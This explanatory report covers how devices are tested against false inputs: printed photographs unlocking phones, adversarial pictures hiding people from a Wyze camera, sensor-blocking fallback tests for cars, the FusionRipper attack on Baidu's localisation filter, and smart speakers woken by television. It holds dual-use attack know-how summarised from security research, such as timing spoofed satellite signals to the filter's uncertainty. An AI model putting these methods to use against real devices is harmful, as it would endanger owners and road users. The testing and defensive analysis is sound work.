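Suppose a laboratory makes the minimum of 100 attempts and 14 succeed. The SAR is 14%, near the middle of the Class 2 band, which runs from 7% to 20%. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a proportion p after n attempts gives

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.14 × 0.86/100) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about 7% to 21%. This is slightly wider than the Class 2 band, so the test has not established that the lock belongs in Class 2.

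The real uncertainty is larger, because ten attempts on one face are not independent. If ten of the 14 successes came from one person's photograph, four from another's and none from the other eight, the lock would be useless for the first person and seem to work perfectly for eight people. Counting each face as a single observation would then give a rough 95% interval from zero to 37%, which covers all three classes and outright failure.

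Android's procedure recommends a margin of error of five percentage points, for which it lists 385 attempts per person. With ten people and 30 seconds per attempt, that takes about 32 hours, while the minimum test takes 50 minutes. The figure of 385 assumes that the lock accepts half of all spoofs, which is the most cautious assumption. Extra attempts would measure the lock's response to those ten faces very precisely but reveal little about anyone else. A laboratory with a few days to spare would probably learn more by enrolling more people.

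### A printed photograph and 208 phones

Which?, the British consumer organisation, runs a simpler test with a printed photograph of the enrolled person. Speight reports in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* that the photograph fooled 133 (64%) of the 208 phones tested between October 2022 and early 2026. The share was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025.

The photographs were basic. For the first published round, in 2023, Which?'s *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo* states that they were of fairly modest resolution and printed on plain paper with an ordinary office printer. A failure is convincing because the spoof takes so little effort, but a pass doesn't show whether the phone would resist a better photograph, a video or a mask.

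According to Darlow's *How we test mobile phones*, Which? buys every phone from a retailer, and an independent laboratory tests them all under identical conditions. However, a spoof acceptance rate (SAR) cannot be calculated from the results, because Which? does not state how many attempts each phone gets or how many succeed.

That number affects which phones fail. A lock that accepts 7% of spoofs meets the limit for Android's highest class, but it has about a 52% chance of opening at least once in ten independent tries. A tester who counts a single unlock as a failure would therefore fail about half of such phones. Which? said in 2023 that photographs fooled the phones "easily and repeatedly", so most of the failures were probably not lucky single unlocks. If a photograph worked on more than 40% of attempts, the phone would exceed even the current limit for Class 1. Publishing the counts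 would distinguish phones with a weak but permitted class of lock from those that break Android's rules.

A photograph unlocked more than half of the phones Which? tested in each of the three years, but the yearly figures are not good evidence of a trend. Which? tests at least 65 phones a year, and in a sample of 65 the drop from 72% to 63% is about six phones. Its staff choose the models and deliberately include cheap ones, so a different mix of brands could change the result by that much. Darlow also says that Which? changed its test methods slightly in 2024, when the figure rose from 53% to 72%, but doesn't say whether the change affected the face test.

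A high price does not guarantee a secure lock. The Motorola Razr 2022, which launched at £949.99, failed in the first round. iPhones passed, as did Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10. The Pixels have no depth sensor for faces, yet Google rates their face unlock as Class 3 and credits machine learning. The ordinary camera still has limits, and Biometric Update notes that sunglasses and poor light stopped the Pixel 8 Pro from recognising its owner. Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones passed the latest tests after the S25 range had failed.

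### The Dutch results

The Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond has been running the test for longer. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports its figures for July 2026. Of the 133 phones tested since June 2023 and still on sale, 92 could be unlocked with a photograph. (133 is also, by coincidence, the number of phones that failed in Britain.) Motorola had 19 of the failures, Oppo 18 and Xiaomi's Redmi brand 16. Apple and Google were the only makers whose face unlock was safe on every device.

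| Tests | Phones tested | Opened to a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Consumentenbond, published January 2019 | 110 | 42 (38%) |
| Which?, August 2022 to May 2023 | 48 | 19 (40%) |
| Which?, October 2022 to early 2026 | 208 | 133 (64%) |
| Consumentenbond, June 2023 to July 2026, phones still on sale | 133 | 92 (69%) |

The two Which? rows overlap. The 2019 figures come from Biometric Update's *More than a third of smartphone facial biometric systems defeated with photo*. WeLiveSecurity (2019) reported that some phones in that round, mostly from LG, failed only with certain settings. A phone's result can therefore depend on the settings the tester chooses, and an owner who chooses a more convenient setting may be less protected than a published pass suggests.

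The British and Dutch percentages may rest partly on the same tests, so they may not be independent confirmations of the same problem. *How we test smartphones*, from the Australian consumer organisation Choice, explains that specialist laboratories in Europe test its phones by a method that consumer organisations from around the world agree on. Choice and Which? have very similar scoring. Both give 15% of the score to battery life, 15% to the display and 2% to security, and both use a robot arm for the battery test and 100 drops for durability. A news report quoted in *Smartphone Facial Recognition Test* (2019), by Catalin Cimpanu, attributes the 2019 study to Consumentenbond "and its international partners".

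Which? and Consumentenbond seem likely enough to share results that their totals should not be added together, though this is unproven and neither appears to have said so publicly. Some models appear in both sets, such as the OnePlus 15, which failed in both. If the same laboratory ran both sets of tests, any mistake in its method would affect both. The percentages could differ only because of the choice of phones, since the Dutch total leaves out models no longer on sale.

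### The figure of 1 in 50,000

In 2023, Which? compared its results with a voluntary standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. Axworthy's *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo* reports that the standard allows a 2D face lock to be fooled no more than once in 50,000 attempts. On that reading, a phone that opened for a photograph even once in a short test would almost certainly be far over the limit.

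However, the figure concerns random strangers. ETSI's *CYBER; Consumer Mobile Device; Part 2* (2023) permits a false acceptance rate of at most 1 in 50,000 for 2D faces, where the threat is "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face and hope to match. The standard expressly excludes spoof detection from its scope. This edition dates from November 2023, a few months after the first Which? report, so an earlier text may have been worded differently. But Android's rules use the same number with the same meaning, a false acceptance rate below 0.002%, and the trade press also describes ETSI's figure this way.

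A phone can therefore meet the ETSI limit and open for its owner's photograph every time. In a city of 500,000 people, a lock with a false acceptance rate of 1 in 50,000 would open for about ten of them if each tried once. That rate does not measure how often a thief with a photograph would succeed, because the photograph shows the right face. Better matching could make the photograph more likely to work if the liveness check stayed the same. The mistake does not affect the Which? results themselves, but the right comparison is with Android's SAR limits, which Axworthy also cites.

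### Warnings and the makers' replies

Which? can recommend a phone that a photograph can unlock only if the phone comes with an adequate warning. Speight defines this as a clear and prominent notice during the main setup, stating that a photograph or a person who looks like the owner could unlock the phone. A sentence in the terms and conditions or behind a "learn more" link does not count. Without this rule, a bad result would hardly affect a phone's ranking, because security makes up only 2% of the total score.

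Xiaomi gave adequate warnings on 26 vulnerable phones tested between 2023 and 2025, and Samsung did so on nine over the past three years. Motorola and OnePlus together had 27 vulnerable models without an adequate warning, and none of the five phones tested from the brand Nothing had one.

Several makers replied that face unlock is meant for convenience. Motorola said it recommends a PIN, password or pattern during setup. Honor referred people who need more security to its models with 3D recognition. Fairphone confirmed that its face unlock is Class 1 and said it was reviewing the wording of its warnings. Nothing and Oppo did not comment.

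OnePlus disagreed that it fails to warn people, since owners of its phones have to read a statement that face unlock is less secure than a fingerprint or a numeric password, and that an object or person of similar appearance could fool it in rare cases. This statement may well meet Android's rules, which require makers of locks with a SAR above 7% to disclose that face unlock may be less secure than a strong PIN and to list the risks. OnePlus and Which? disagree about how specific the warning has to be. "Rare cases" also seems too mild for phones that unlocked for a photo printed on office paper, unless the laboratory needed many attempts.

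Consumentenbond is stricter. Its director, Sandra Molenaar, says that a phone should have good face recognition or none at all. The argument for this view is that a warning does not strengthen the lock, and people who set up a phone in a hurry may not read it. But some owners would otherwise use no lock, and a weak one is better for them than none. Figures on how many owners switch face unlock off after reading the warning would help settle the question, but neither organisation has published any.

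HMD, which makes Nokia phones, said in 2023 that its own tests with printed pictures had found no problem, although Which? had fooled two Nokia models. Both results could be correct if the photographs, lighting or angles differed, and Android's test procedure includes a calibration step because of such differences. Google told Which? at the time that makers alone choose the class of their lock and are responsible for meeting its requirements. According to a more recent article in Biometric Update, devices need independent testing of their spoof acceptance rate (SAR). Buyers seldom see the result because the rules strongly recommend, but do not require, that makers disclose the class.

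### What a fooled lock gives away

A thief who gets past the lock screen can read messages, look through photographs and send email, which may be enough to reset the passwords of other accounts. The owner sees no sign of this, so it is a silent failure.

Banking is better protected because it has a separate check, so a photograph that unlocks the phone does not also give access to the bank account. Android does not let apps use a Class 1 lock to sign their users in. In 2023, Axworthy found 12 British banks and building societies that accepted face recognition only on iPhones, while the Co-operative Bank required a Class 3 lock. Google Wallet also required a Class 3 lock for larger payments, though a thief could still see recent purchases and the last four digits of the owner's cards.

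Which? advises owners of vulnerable phones to use a PIN or fingerprint instead of face unlock. Speight rates fingerprint sensors as highly secure because they need the owner to be physically present. That rating is a little generous, since Android's procedure also tests fingerprint readers with copies of prints left on surfaces, and Which? has published no comparable results for them. The advice is still sensible because such a copy takes much more work to make than a photograph.

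### Inside one phone's liveness check

Consumer tests show that a phone unlocked but not why. In *Facial Recognition Research*, Gonzalez and Moles (2022), of the security firm IOActive, tested five phones from the outside and also examined one phone's software. The five were the Samsung Galaxy S10+, OnePlus 7 Pro, Nokia 9 PureView, Xiaomi Mi 9 and Vivo V15 Pro, all of which relied on an ordinary front camera.

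The testers enrolled five people and normally made 20 attempts per person on each phone, for a total of 100 per phone. They bypassed every phone for at least one person. Five faces is only half of Android's current minimum, so the results depend heavily on who took part. The testers reported only whether a flat image opened each phone reliably, occasionally or never, and published no SAR for any of the phones.

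The results differed among the five people, who came from three ethnic groups. Gonzalez and Moles suggest that the cameras may capture less contrast in some faces, or that the training images may not have been varied enough. They add that five people are too few to establish a link with ethnicity. Such a difference would matter to buyers because face unlock could be secure for the people tested in the laboratory but easy to fool when the phone belongs to someone else.

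The pair then examined the face unlock app on the OnePlus 7 Pro. The app first checked that the picture contained a whole, well-lit face that was turned to the camera with its eyes open. It next calculated a liveness score, then extracted the facial features and used the phone's secure hardware to compare them with the owner's. The phone unlocked if the face matched and a value the programmers named "hackerValue" was below 0.95.

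If that value runs from 0 to 1 and measures the likelihood of a spoof, the phone rejected a matching face only when it rated a spoof as almost certain. Such a setting would rarely reject the owner by mistake but would let many spoofs through. Gonzalez and Moles do not explain the scale, so this is only a plausible reading. Testing the phone from outside could not reveal this choice of threshold, because the phone would unlock whether the photograph scored just below the threshold or far below it.

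The phone calculated the liveness score outside its secure hardware, which it first used in the next step, when it compared the features. Protecting the comparison does not help if the photograph has already passed as a live face. The app also logged its internal values while it assessed a face, and the pair planned to use them to improve their spoofs. An attacker with the same access would no longer have to guess which changes helped.

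All five phones ran Android 10, so these results are weak evidence about current models. Android has since tightened its requirements, and from Android 13 makers must measure the SAR of even Class 1 locks. The rules still only recommend a liveness check and rely on the SAR limits to make one necessary in practice. The Pixel 8, released in 2023, reached Class 3 with an ordinary camera. But in the latest Which? tests, a printed photograph still fooled the OnePlus 13 and OnePlus 15, which are newer models from the brand that Gonzalez and Moles examined.

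### Person detection in a home camera

With a security camera, the more worrying error is a missed detection. In *AI'll Be Watching You*, Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024), of the AI security company HiddenLayer, studied low-cost Wyze home cameras. A model in the camera detects people, vehicles, pets, packages and faces, and the owner receives an alert about a person only if the model's confidence is above 0.5.

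The team used a software flaw to take full control of a camera. They could then give the model images of their choice and read its confidence scores, which the camera does not normally report with its detections. They found, for instance, that the model did not classify a face by itself as a person.

They then laid pictures of other objects over images of people and noted which lowered the model's confidence most. Finally, they printed the most effective pictures, and someone held them up in front of a real camera. As a control, the team digitally masked out the printed picture in the resulting images and ran the model again.

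| Picture held in front of the person | Confidence in "person" | Same image with the picture masked out | Other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | No person detected | 0.82 | Vehicle, 0.87 |
| Dog | 0.45 | 0.81 | Pet, 0.74 |

The masked area covers the same part of the body as the picture, like the blank board in the light-bulb experiment on thermal cameras. The model still found the person easily with the mask, so the picture's content must have caused most of the loss in detection.

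The scores also distinguish two failures that would look the same to the owner. With the dog, the person score fell just short of the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would have produced an alert, but probably also more phantom detections on other days. With the car, a lower threshold would not have helped, because the model detected no person at all.

Tracey and colleagues demonstrated the effect but did not measure an attack success rate. They reported one image for each picture and did not give the number of attempts. They found that the effect was inconsistent and that small changes in distance or angle could alter it. They concluded that the pictures were not practical for a real attack. A burglar would have to hold the picture correctly while walking towards the camera, without knowing what the model was detecting.

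The team also changed the camera's settings so that it labelled a person as a package. This worked more reliably, but it requires control of the camera, so it is not a test with a false input.

Wyze fixed the flaw that let the team into the camera on the V3 Pro in January 2024, but the same flaw then appeared in the newer V4, and Wyze fixed it there after the team reported it. A new camera can evidently lack fixes made to an older one, which is a good reason to repeat old tests. The fixes were to the camera's software, and the team reports no change to the person-detection model. The team announced further work on adversarial examples in the physical world. No consumer organisation appears to have tested home cameras from several brands with such pictures, so buyers of security cameras have no equivalent of the phone tables.

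## How fallback is tested

When a printed picture of a car hid a person from the Wyze camera, the camera reported a vehicle and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Most of the tests described so far measure only how often a false input succeeds. In a fallback test, the tester assumes that some inputs will be bad and measures how the device handles them.

### The procedure

The tester first lists the fallbacks the maker claims. For the imaginary oven, these might be a beep when the heat map is unreliable, then a shutdown if nobody presses a button. Without this list, it is hard to tell whether a fallback worked or the device stopped for another reason. An oven that switches off when its sensor is covered may have detected the cover, or its model may have classified the kitchen as empty.

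The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as a safe state. Switching off is safe for an oven, but a car that stops steering in a bend is in more danger than one that slows down in its lane.

The tester then presents four kinds of input:

- **Blocked:** a cover over the sensor.
- **Noisy:** steam or grease in front of it.
- **Contradictory:** two sources that disagree, as when someone opens the oven door while the heat sensor registers nobody.
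- **Plausible but false:** a hot-water bottle or a warm dummy in an empty kitchen.

Genuine inputs are needed as a control, because an oven that shut down whatever happened would pass all four tests.

For each run, the tester records whether the device detects the problem, how long it takes to reach the safe state, what still works, what it tells the user and how it recovers. Timing should start when the input becomes faulty, because an oven that takes ten minutes to detect a covered sensor and one second to switch off has been heating for ten minutes without reliable sensor input. The tester should check recovery separately, because a device can resume while the sensor is still half covered, or stay locked after someone has cleaned the sensor.

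### Covered sensors in cars

The most detailed public tests of this kind are for cars that steer and keep their distance while the driver supervises. Euro NCAP (2026), which rates new cars for European buyers, includes a "System Failure" test in its protocol for assisted driving. The manufacturer first fills in a questionnaire about what it expects to happen when each sensor is blocked. The laboratory then covers the sensors one at a time in three situations.

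| When the laboratory covers the sensor | What the car has to do | Points | Extra points for a visual warning within five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the car starts | Refuse to engage assistance after a two-minute drive | 8 | 2 |
| While moving, with assistance off | Refuse to engage assistance two minutes later | 4 | 1 |
| While moving, with assistance on | Cancel assistance within two minutes | 8 | 2 |

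The laboratory repeats the tests on cameras and laser scanners with half of the view covered. Partial blockage is probably harder for the car to detect because the rest of the picture still looks normal.

A manufacturer may instead declare that the car performs just as well without a particular sensor. The laboratory then covers that sensor and repeats a braking or steering test, normally at the highest speed at which the car passed before. If the car fails, it gets no points for that sensor.

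The time limits are rather generous. A car travelling at 30 km/h can drive for two minutes, or one kilometre, with a covered sensor and still get full points. A car that cancels assistance but shows no visual warning keeps 8 of the 10 points for that situation. Another part of the protocol gives a few points for a sound or vibration when assistance decreases, but the weighting still seems too lenient, because the fallback is the driver, who has to know when to take over.

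Euro NCAP is stricter about the camera that watches the driver. To earn points for detecting distraction, the car must switch assistance off within ten seconds of the monitor failing, for example when it is completely blocked. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) includes an everyday example for cameras mounted behind the steering wheel, in which the driver's hand blocks the camera while gripping the top of the wheel.

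The protocol also tests how a car reacts when the driver becomes unresponsive. It gives up to 15 of the 100 points for "Safety Backup" to cars that stop in a controlled way or slow to a crawl. The test driver may keep both eyes shut for at least 13 seconds to trigger this reaction. *Euro NCAP*, a summary by the European Transport Safety Council, presents rewarding these interventions as one of the main changes for 2026.

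The published scores give little information about how cars handle blocked sensors. Sagathevan (2025) reports that the Porsche Macan scored 92% for Safety Backup in the June 2025 round, and Business Motoring's *Euro NCAP scores Kia, Toyota high on assisted driving* lists it among four cars rated "Very Good". In the current protocol, blocked sensors account for a quarter of that score and collision avoidance for half. If the weights were the same in 2025, the Macan lost between 0 and 8 of the 25 points for blocked sensors, but a buyer cannot tell how many.

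### Inattentive drivers and blocked monitors

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, focuses on how a car monitors its driver. Under its 2024 protocol, *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation*, testers cover the camera lens, hide the driver's face behind thin cloth, and have the driver face forward while looking down. They also have the driver hold a phone-sized block. In one version of that test, they spoof the driver's hands with an object on the steering wheel. They may first adjust the object so that it doesn't switch the system off, much as Android's calibration step looks for the best position for a photograph.

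A system gets no credit for tracking the driver's eyes or head unless it also detects a covered camera and, in at least one of two tests, a covered face. This rule is sensible because a monitor that fails without warning when something blocks it provides false reassurance.

If the driver looks away with both hands occupied, the best rating requires two forms of alert within 10 seconds, such as a sound and a light. By 20 seconds, the car must add a third form or start to slow down. For full marks on emergency procedures, it must start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip. At the test speed of 72 km/h, a car travels 700 metres in 35 seconds. The lock-out may begin only after the driver has taken back control, because an unconscious driver still needs the car to steer.

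IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rates one of 14 systems acceptable overall, two marginal and 11 poor. Ford's two systems alerted the driver immediately when testers covered the lens or the driver's face, but did not detect that the driver's hands were occupied. BMW's system did not react when testers covered either one. Lexus Teammate began its alerts 4 seconds after the driver looked away and started to slow the car after 16 seconds, in which time a car travels about 320 metres at the test speed. Three other systems, one from Lexus and two from Genesis, took no emergency action.

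The overall rating is a poor guide to fallback, as some of the category results in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* show.

| System | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Safety features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise | Poor | Good | Good | Good | Marginal |
| Ford BlueCruise | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor | Poor |
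| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

No system did better at driver monitoring than Ford's two, but both were rated poor overall. This is because the scoring system adds up penalty points and rates any total above 49 as poor. A poor result for safety features, for example because the automation can run with the seat belt unfastened, adds 50 points by itself. BlueCruise's other penalties total 23 points, which would have earned an acceptable rating. GM has the only complete set of emergency procedures but poor driver monitoring.

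Some systems also switched off without alerting the driver. Volvo's did so when the driver unfastened the seat belt, and BMW's and one of Nissan's did so when a key safety feature was disengaged. A driver who does not know the car has stopped steering may not take over in time, but a tester who recorded only that the system switched off would count the shutdown as a success.

IIHS runs most tests three times and scores the worst run, which is stricter than averaging them. But with only three runs, a system that passes them all could still have a true failure rate of up to about 63%, at the 95% confidence level. IIHS also relies on the manufacturer to confirm the call for help and the lock-out. The results are weak evidence about cars on sale now, because the ratings cover model years only up to 2024 and the Tesla software tested predated the company's December 2023 recall.

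### Why a plausible input is the hardest case

A covered lens or a broken wire changes the data abruptly, so a device can detect it fairly easily. Appliance makers already have to deal with such faults. IEC 60335-1, the general safety standard for household appliances, includes tests in which a laboratory creates electronic faults one at a time, such as a short circuit or a broken connection, and checks that the appliance stays safe. IEC 60730-1, which covers automatic controls, requires safety-related software to detect faults such as corrupted memory or a clock running at the wrong speed. A broken sensor wire in the oven is a fault of this type, but a hot-water bottle on a chair is not, because every component is working properly.

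Fallback usually starts when a reading looks wrong, and a good spoof looks right. The attack FusionRipper, which Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested on software for self-driving cars, shows how a false input can even make the device reject the correct ones. The software, from the Chinese company Baidu, estimates the car's position from satellite signals, a laser scanner and motion sensors. It uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position and then corrects the prediction with each new reading. For a single direction, such as left to right across the lane, the correction is

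new estimate = x + K(z − x), where K = P / (P + R)

Here x is the predicted position and z is the reading. P and R are the variances (squared uncertainties) of the prediction and the reading. The less certain the prediction is, the closer K is to 1 and the more the filter relies on the reading. Before making the correction, the filter checks for outliers and treats a reading as one if

(z − x)² / (P + R) > 3.84

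This check is a small fallback, since the filter can reject a suspicious reading and continue with its other sensors. But P is also in the denominator, so the filter accepts larger errors when its prediction is uncertain.

Suppose the satellite reading has an uncertainty of 5 centimetres. If the prediction has the same uncertainty, the filter accepts readings up to 14 centimetres off and moves halfway towards them, so one false reading can shift the estimate by 7 centimetres at most. If the prediction's uncertainty grows to 20 centimetres, perhaps because the laser scans match the map poorly, the filter accepts a reading that is 40 centimetres off and moves 94% of the way towards it, leaving the estimate 38 centimetres off.

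The correction also reduces the filter's uncertainty to about 5 centimetres again. The laser scanner's next reading gives the true position, but it is 38 centimetres from the estimate, far beyond the new limit of 14, so the filter treats the correct sensor as faulty. These numbers are invented, and a real filter's uncertainty also grows between readings, but Shen and colleagues found the same "take-over effect" in Baidu's software.

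The filter offered some protection. Even when the team looked for the strongest possible effect on a real recording, 71% of the results were deviations of less than 50 centimetres, while leaving the road required more than 90. The successful cases began when the filter was relatively uncertain, which happened at unpredictable times. FusionRipper waits for such a period and then rapidly increases the false offset. On six recorded drives, with attacks lasting up to two minutes, it shifted the position estimate far enough to send a car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the opposite lane in at least 91.3%.

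Those rates are for the best attack settings on each drive. With settings chosen in advance, average success was 84.2% and 80.7%, which is probably closer to what a real attacker could expect. The attacker would also have to follow the car and track its position accurately. The evaluation used recorded sensor data, so it is stronger evidence of the attack's effect on the position estimate than of its effect on a car in traffic.

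The result of a fallback test can depend on when the false signal is sent. A tester who tried a false signal once, when the filter's uncertainty was low, would probably have concluded that combining sensors solved the problem. Testers should therefore repeat the plausible input under conditions that increase the device's uncertainty, such as a dark kitchen for an oven that also has a camera.

Some false inputs are hard to recognise afterwards. Zhang and colleagues grade the errors that attacks cause in vehicles by intensity, and their lowest grade includes errors indistinguishable from ordinary faults. A maker that looks only for unusual readings would miss these.

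### When the fallback is the target

An attacker may want to trigger the fallback. Xu and colleagues describe a drone that lands because false satellite signals make it appear to be inside a no-fly zone. The landing rule works as designed, but the attacker decides where the drone lands. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues describe false laser reflections that make a self-driving car brake hard for a vehicle that does not exist. A test record should therefore note whether a false input can trigger the fallback and what harm that could do.

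There seem to be no published trials of fallback in household robots. In a review of humanoid robot security, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici scored three real robots between 39.9% and 79.5%. They calculated the scores by comparing 39 known attacks with 35 defences, weighted by risk, so the scores can't replace a physical test, such as covering a robot's camera and watching whether it stops before the stairs. Drone research includes real attacks, but it usually reports whether the attack worked and seldom how long the drone took to detect it or how it recovered.

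### Fallbacks that do not wait for a suspicious reading

A fallback can avoid the problem of plausible inputs if its trigger does not depend on the sensor. Motorola told Speight that its phones require a manual code after a restart or after four idle hours, even if the owner uses face unlock. This rule works even against spoofs that the camera accepts, such as a photograph of the owner.

Under the four-hour rule, someone who finds a phone the next morning needs the code, but someone who picks it up ten minutes after its owner last used it can still try a photograph. A shorter limit would protect more people but make them type the code more often. Speight reports the rule as Motorola's statement, not as a test result. A tester could check it by leaving the phone untouched for slightly more than four hours, then presenting the owner's face and seeing whether the phone asks for the code.

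Another fallback is to limit what a weak lock can open. Android, for example, doesn't allow Class 1 face unlock in financial apps. The tester should check which apps a successful spoof still opens.

Android applied the same principle to "trust agents", features that keep a phone unlocked in circumstances it treats as safe. Since Android 10, trust agents can extend the time a phone stays unlocked but cannot unlock a locked one. A false signal can therefore prolong access only after the owner has unlocked the phone.

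The oven could have a similar rule, such as requiring a button press every 45 minutes regardless of what the heat sensor registers. This would limit the harm from a hot-water bottle without improving the model, but it would also interrupt every long roast.

### The cost of caution

Even a fairly accurate check can cause far more interruptions than it prevents attacks, because attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 commands to a voice assistant is injected, and that a check catches 95% of injected commands but wrongly stops 2% of genuine ones. If p is the share of injected commands, d the share of those that the check catches and f the share of genuine commands that it stops, then

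false trips per attack caught = f(1 − p) / (d × p) = (0.02 × 0.9999) / (0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 210

In a household that gives 20 commands a day, the check would trip falsely every two or three days and catch an attack about once every 17 months. The attack rate used here, 1 in 10,000 commands, is only an assumption. If attacks were ten times rarer, the check would trip falsely about 2,100 times for each attack it caught.

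Whether 210 interruptions per attack caught is too many depends on what each interruption involves. If the assistant asks "Did you say that?" and answering takes five seconds, the household loses about 17 minutes for each attack caught, which is reasonable for keeping a stranger from opening the front door. If the check cancels the command without explanation, people will probably switch it off long before it catches an attack.

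Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% only reduces the number of false trips per attack caught from 210 to 200, while halving the false-trip rate halves that number. The speech-separation defence described earlier blocked 35% of harmless requests mixed with the sound of an office meeting. In such a room, it would produce more than 3,600 false trips per attack caught, even at its best detection rate.

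Applying the check only to risky commands is more promising. If one genuine command in 50 unlocks a door or spends money, and attackers use only such commands, false alarms fall from 210 to about 4 per attack caught. But attackers may not limit themselves to risky commands, since a series of harmless-looking ones could also do damage.

Low false-trip rates are hard to confirm in a laboratory. To show with 95% confidence that a check stops fewer than 2% of genuine commands, a tester needs about 150 genuine commands with no false trips. In the example, having only one false trip per attack caught would require a rate of about 1 in 10,500, and confirming that rate would take more than 31,000 genuine commands with no false trips.

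Euro NCAP has started to count irrelevant driver-monitoring warnings during test drives on public roads, and it may withhold the points for a feature that causes serious problems. Adriano Palao, a technical manager at Euro NCAP, said in What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* that "we could no longer ignore the problem of driver frustration". The protocol also lets manufacturers delay some distraction warnings on easier stretches of road, for example from 3 seconds to at most 4.5. Both measures are sensible because a monitor can't protect drivers who have switched it off in irritation.

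### A sample record for the oven

The record below is invented. The maker claims that the oven switches off after five minutes with nobody in view. If the heat map is unreliable, the oven should beep, show a message and switch off two minutes later unless someone presses a button. The tester runs each input ten times without pressing the button and stops each run after an hour.

| Input | Result in ten runs | Slowest time to switch off | What still worked afterwards | What the user was told | Recovery |
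|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty kitchen (control) | Switched off in 10 | 5 min 10 s | Clock, light | "Nobody detected" | Button press |
| Sensor covered, empty kitchen | Cover detected in 10 | 2 min 15 s | Clock, light | Beep, "Sensor blocked" | Button press, but only after uncovering |
| Steam, empty kitchen | Problem detected in 7, phantom cook in 3 | 14 min | Clock, light | Beep and message in 7, "Nobody detected" in 3 | Button press |
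| Person behind a screen opens the oven door | Disagreement missed in 10 | 5 min 10 s | Clock, light | "Nobody detected" (wrong) | Button press |
| Hot-water bottle on a chair, empty kitchen | Phantom cook in 10 | Stayed on for the full hour | Everything, including the heating | Nothing | No fallback to recover from |
| Cook standing still beside a hot pan (control) | Stayed on in 8, false trip in 2 | 5 min 10 s in the false trips | Clock, light | "Nobody detected" (wrong) | Button press |

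The oven switched off within the hour in 30 of the 40 runs with a bad input. The other ten runs all involved the same ordinary household object, and the oven gave no warning in any of them. A summary score of 75% would hide both facts. The two false trips came from only ten runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The tester would need many more runs with real cooks before telling a buyer how often the oven will switch off unnecessarily.

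## Records from devices in use

Smart speakers provide the fullest public record of false inputs in ordinary use. They listen all day and light up when they detect their wake word, and some keep a log of activations that the owner can read. A phantom detection occurs when a speaker wakes without its wake word, and a television can cause one without any attacker. The best counts come from two laboratory studies in 2020, which played ordinary programmes to speakers rather than computed sounds.

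### Woken by the television

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of 12 television series to seven smart speakers in the United States. They repeated the test in Britain without the Microsoft speaker, which was not sold there, and played everything twice in each country. A camera recorded when a speaker lit up, and they searched the subtitles around that moment for the wake word. They counted the activation as accidental if the word was missing.

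The study's headline figure of up to 0.95 accidental activations an hour comes from the worst of 132 combinations of speaker, wake word and series. In that combination, an older Echo Dot set to respond to "Echo" activated about ten times during 11 hours of *Riverdale*. The worst speaker overall, a Harman Kardon Invoke with Microsoft's Cortana, activated at 54 different points in the 134 hours. It could have activated at each point in one or both rounds, so it did so between 54 and 108 times in 268 hours of listening, or 0.2 to 0.4 times an hour. With the television on for four hours a day, that would be roughly once a day.

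Before the paper appeared, TechRadar's *Your smart speaker could be listening in on your conversations by accident* reported an even higher figure of up to 19 activations a day, based on preliminary results from Dubois and colleagues. The team says on its project page that improved analysis has superseded those results.

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) tested 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber with 13 samples of television, news and recorded speech, each a day long. They replayed each suspected trigger ten times, and two reviewers checked that nobody had said the wake word or a related word. These are the results for the English wake words.

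| Wake word | Accidental triggers in 312 hours of material | Hours of material per trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 197 | 1.6 |
| Alexa | 99 | 3.2 |
| Computer | 77 | 4.1 |
| Amazon | 57 | 5.5 |
| Echo | 43 | 7.3 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 16 | 19.5 |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 39 |

Many of the triggers sounded like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa". Six hours of noise without speech or music triggered nothing.

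Cortana did worst in both studies, but the results for Apple and Amazon differed. Apple's HomePod was among the worst in the first study, with 51 triggers, but had the fewest of the English-language smart speakers in the second. Among Amazon's wake words, "Alexa" was one of the better choices in the first study and the worst in the second.

The teams' counting methods probably explain part of the difference. Dubois and colleagues counted every activation, though most occurred in fewer than a quarter of the plays. Schönherr and colleagues dropped any that did not recur in the replays. Only about nine of the HomePod's 51 activations in the Dubois study recurred in more than three-quarters of the plays, which is much closer to the eight in the Schönherr study. The fuller count seems more relevant to privacy, since a family says most sentences only once and the speaker can still record them.

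### What happens after a false wake-up

After the small model in a speaker wakes it, a larger model on the maker's server checks the sound again and can stop the recording, which acts as a kind of fallback. Schönherr and colleagues found that this second check let through about half of the accidental triggers for some wake words, but only 8 of Cortana's 197. Cortana's poor result in the table is therefore weak evidence of how often it would have acted on what it heard.

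Even a successful server check comes slightly too late to protect privacy. The Echo that the team took apart had uploaded at least one or two seconds of sound before the server stopped it. When the server also failed to recognise a false activation, the upload could easily last ten seconds or more. In the tests by Dubois and colleagues, the median false activation lasted four seconds or less on every speaker, but a tenth of the HomePod's lasted at least ten seconds.

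The light on the speaker was a fairly reliable sign that it had activated. For the Amazon and Google speakers, the camera and the makers' logs agreed on 96% to 99% of accidental activations. Four activations recorded by the camera were missing from the logs, and for three of them the network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. An owner who checked the log would miss very few activations.

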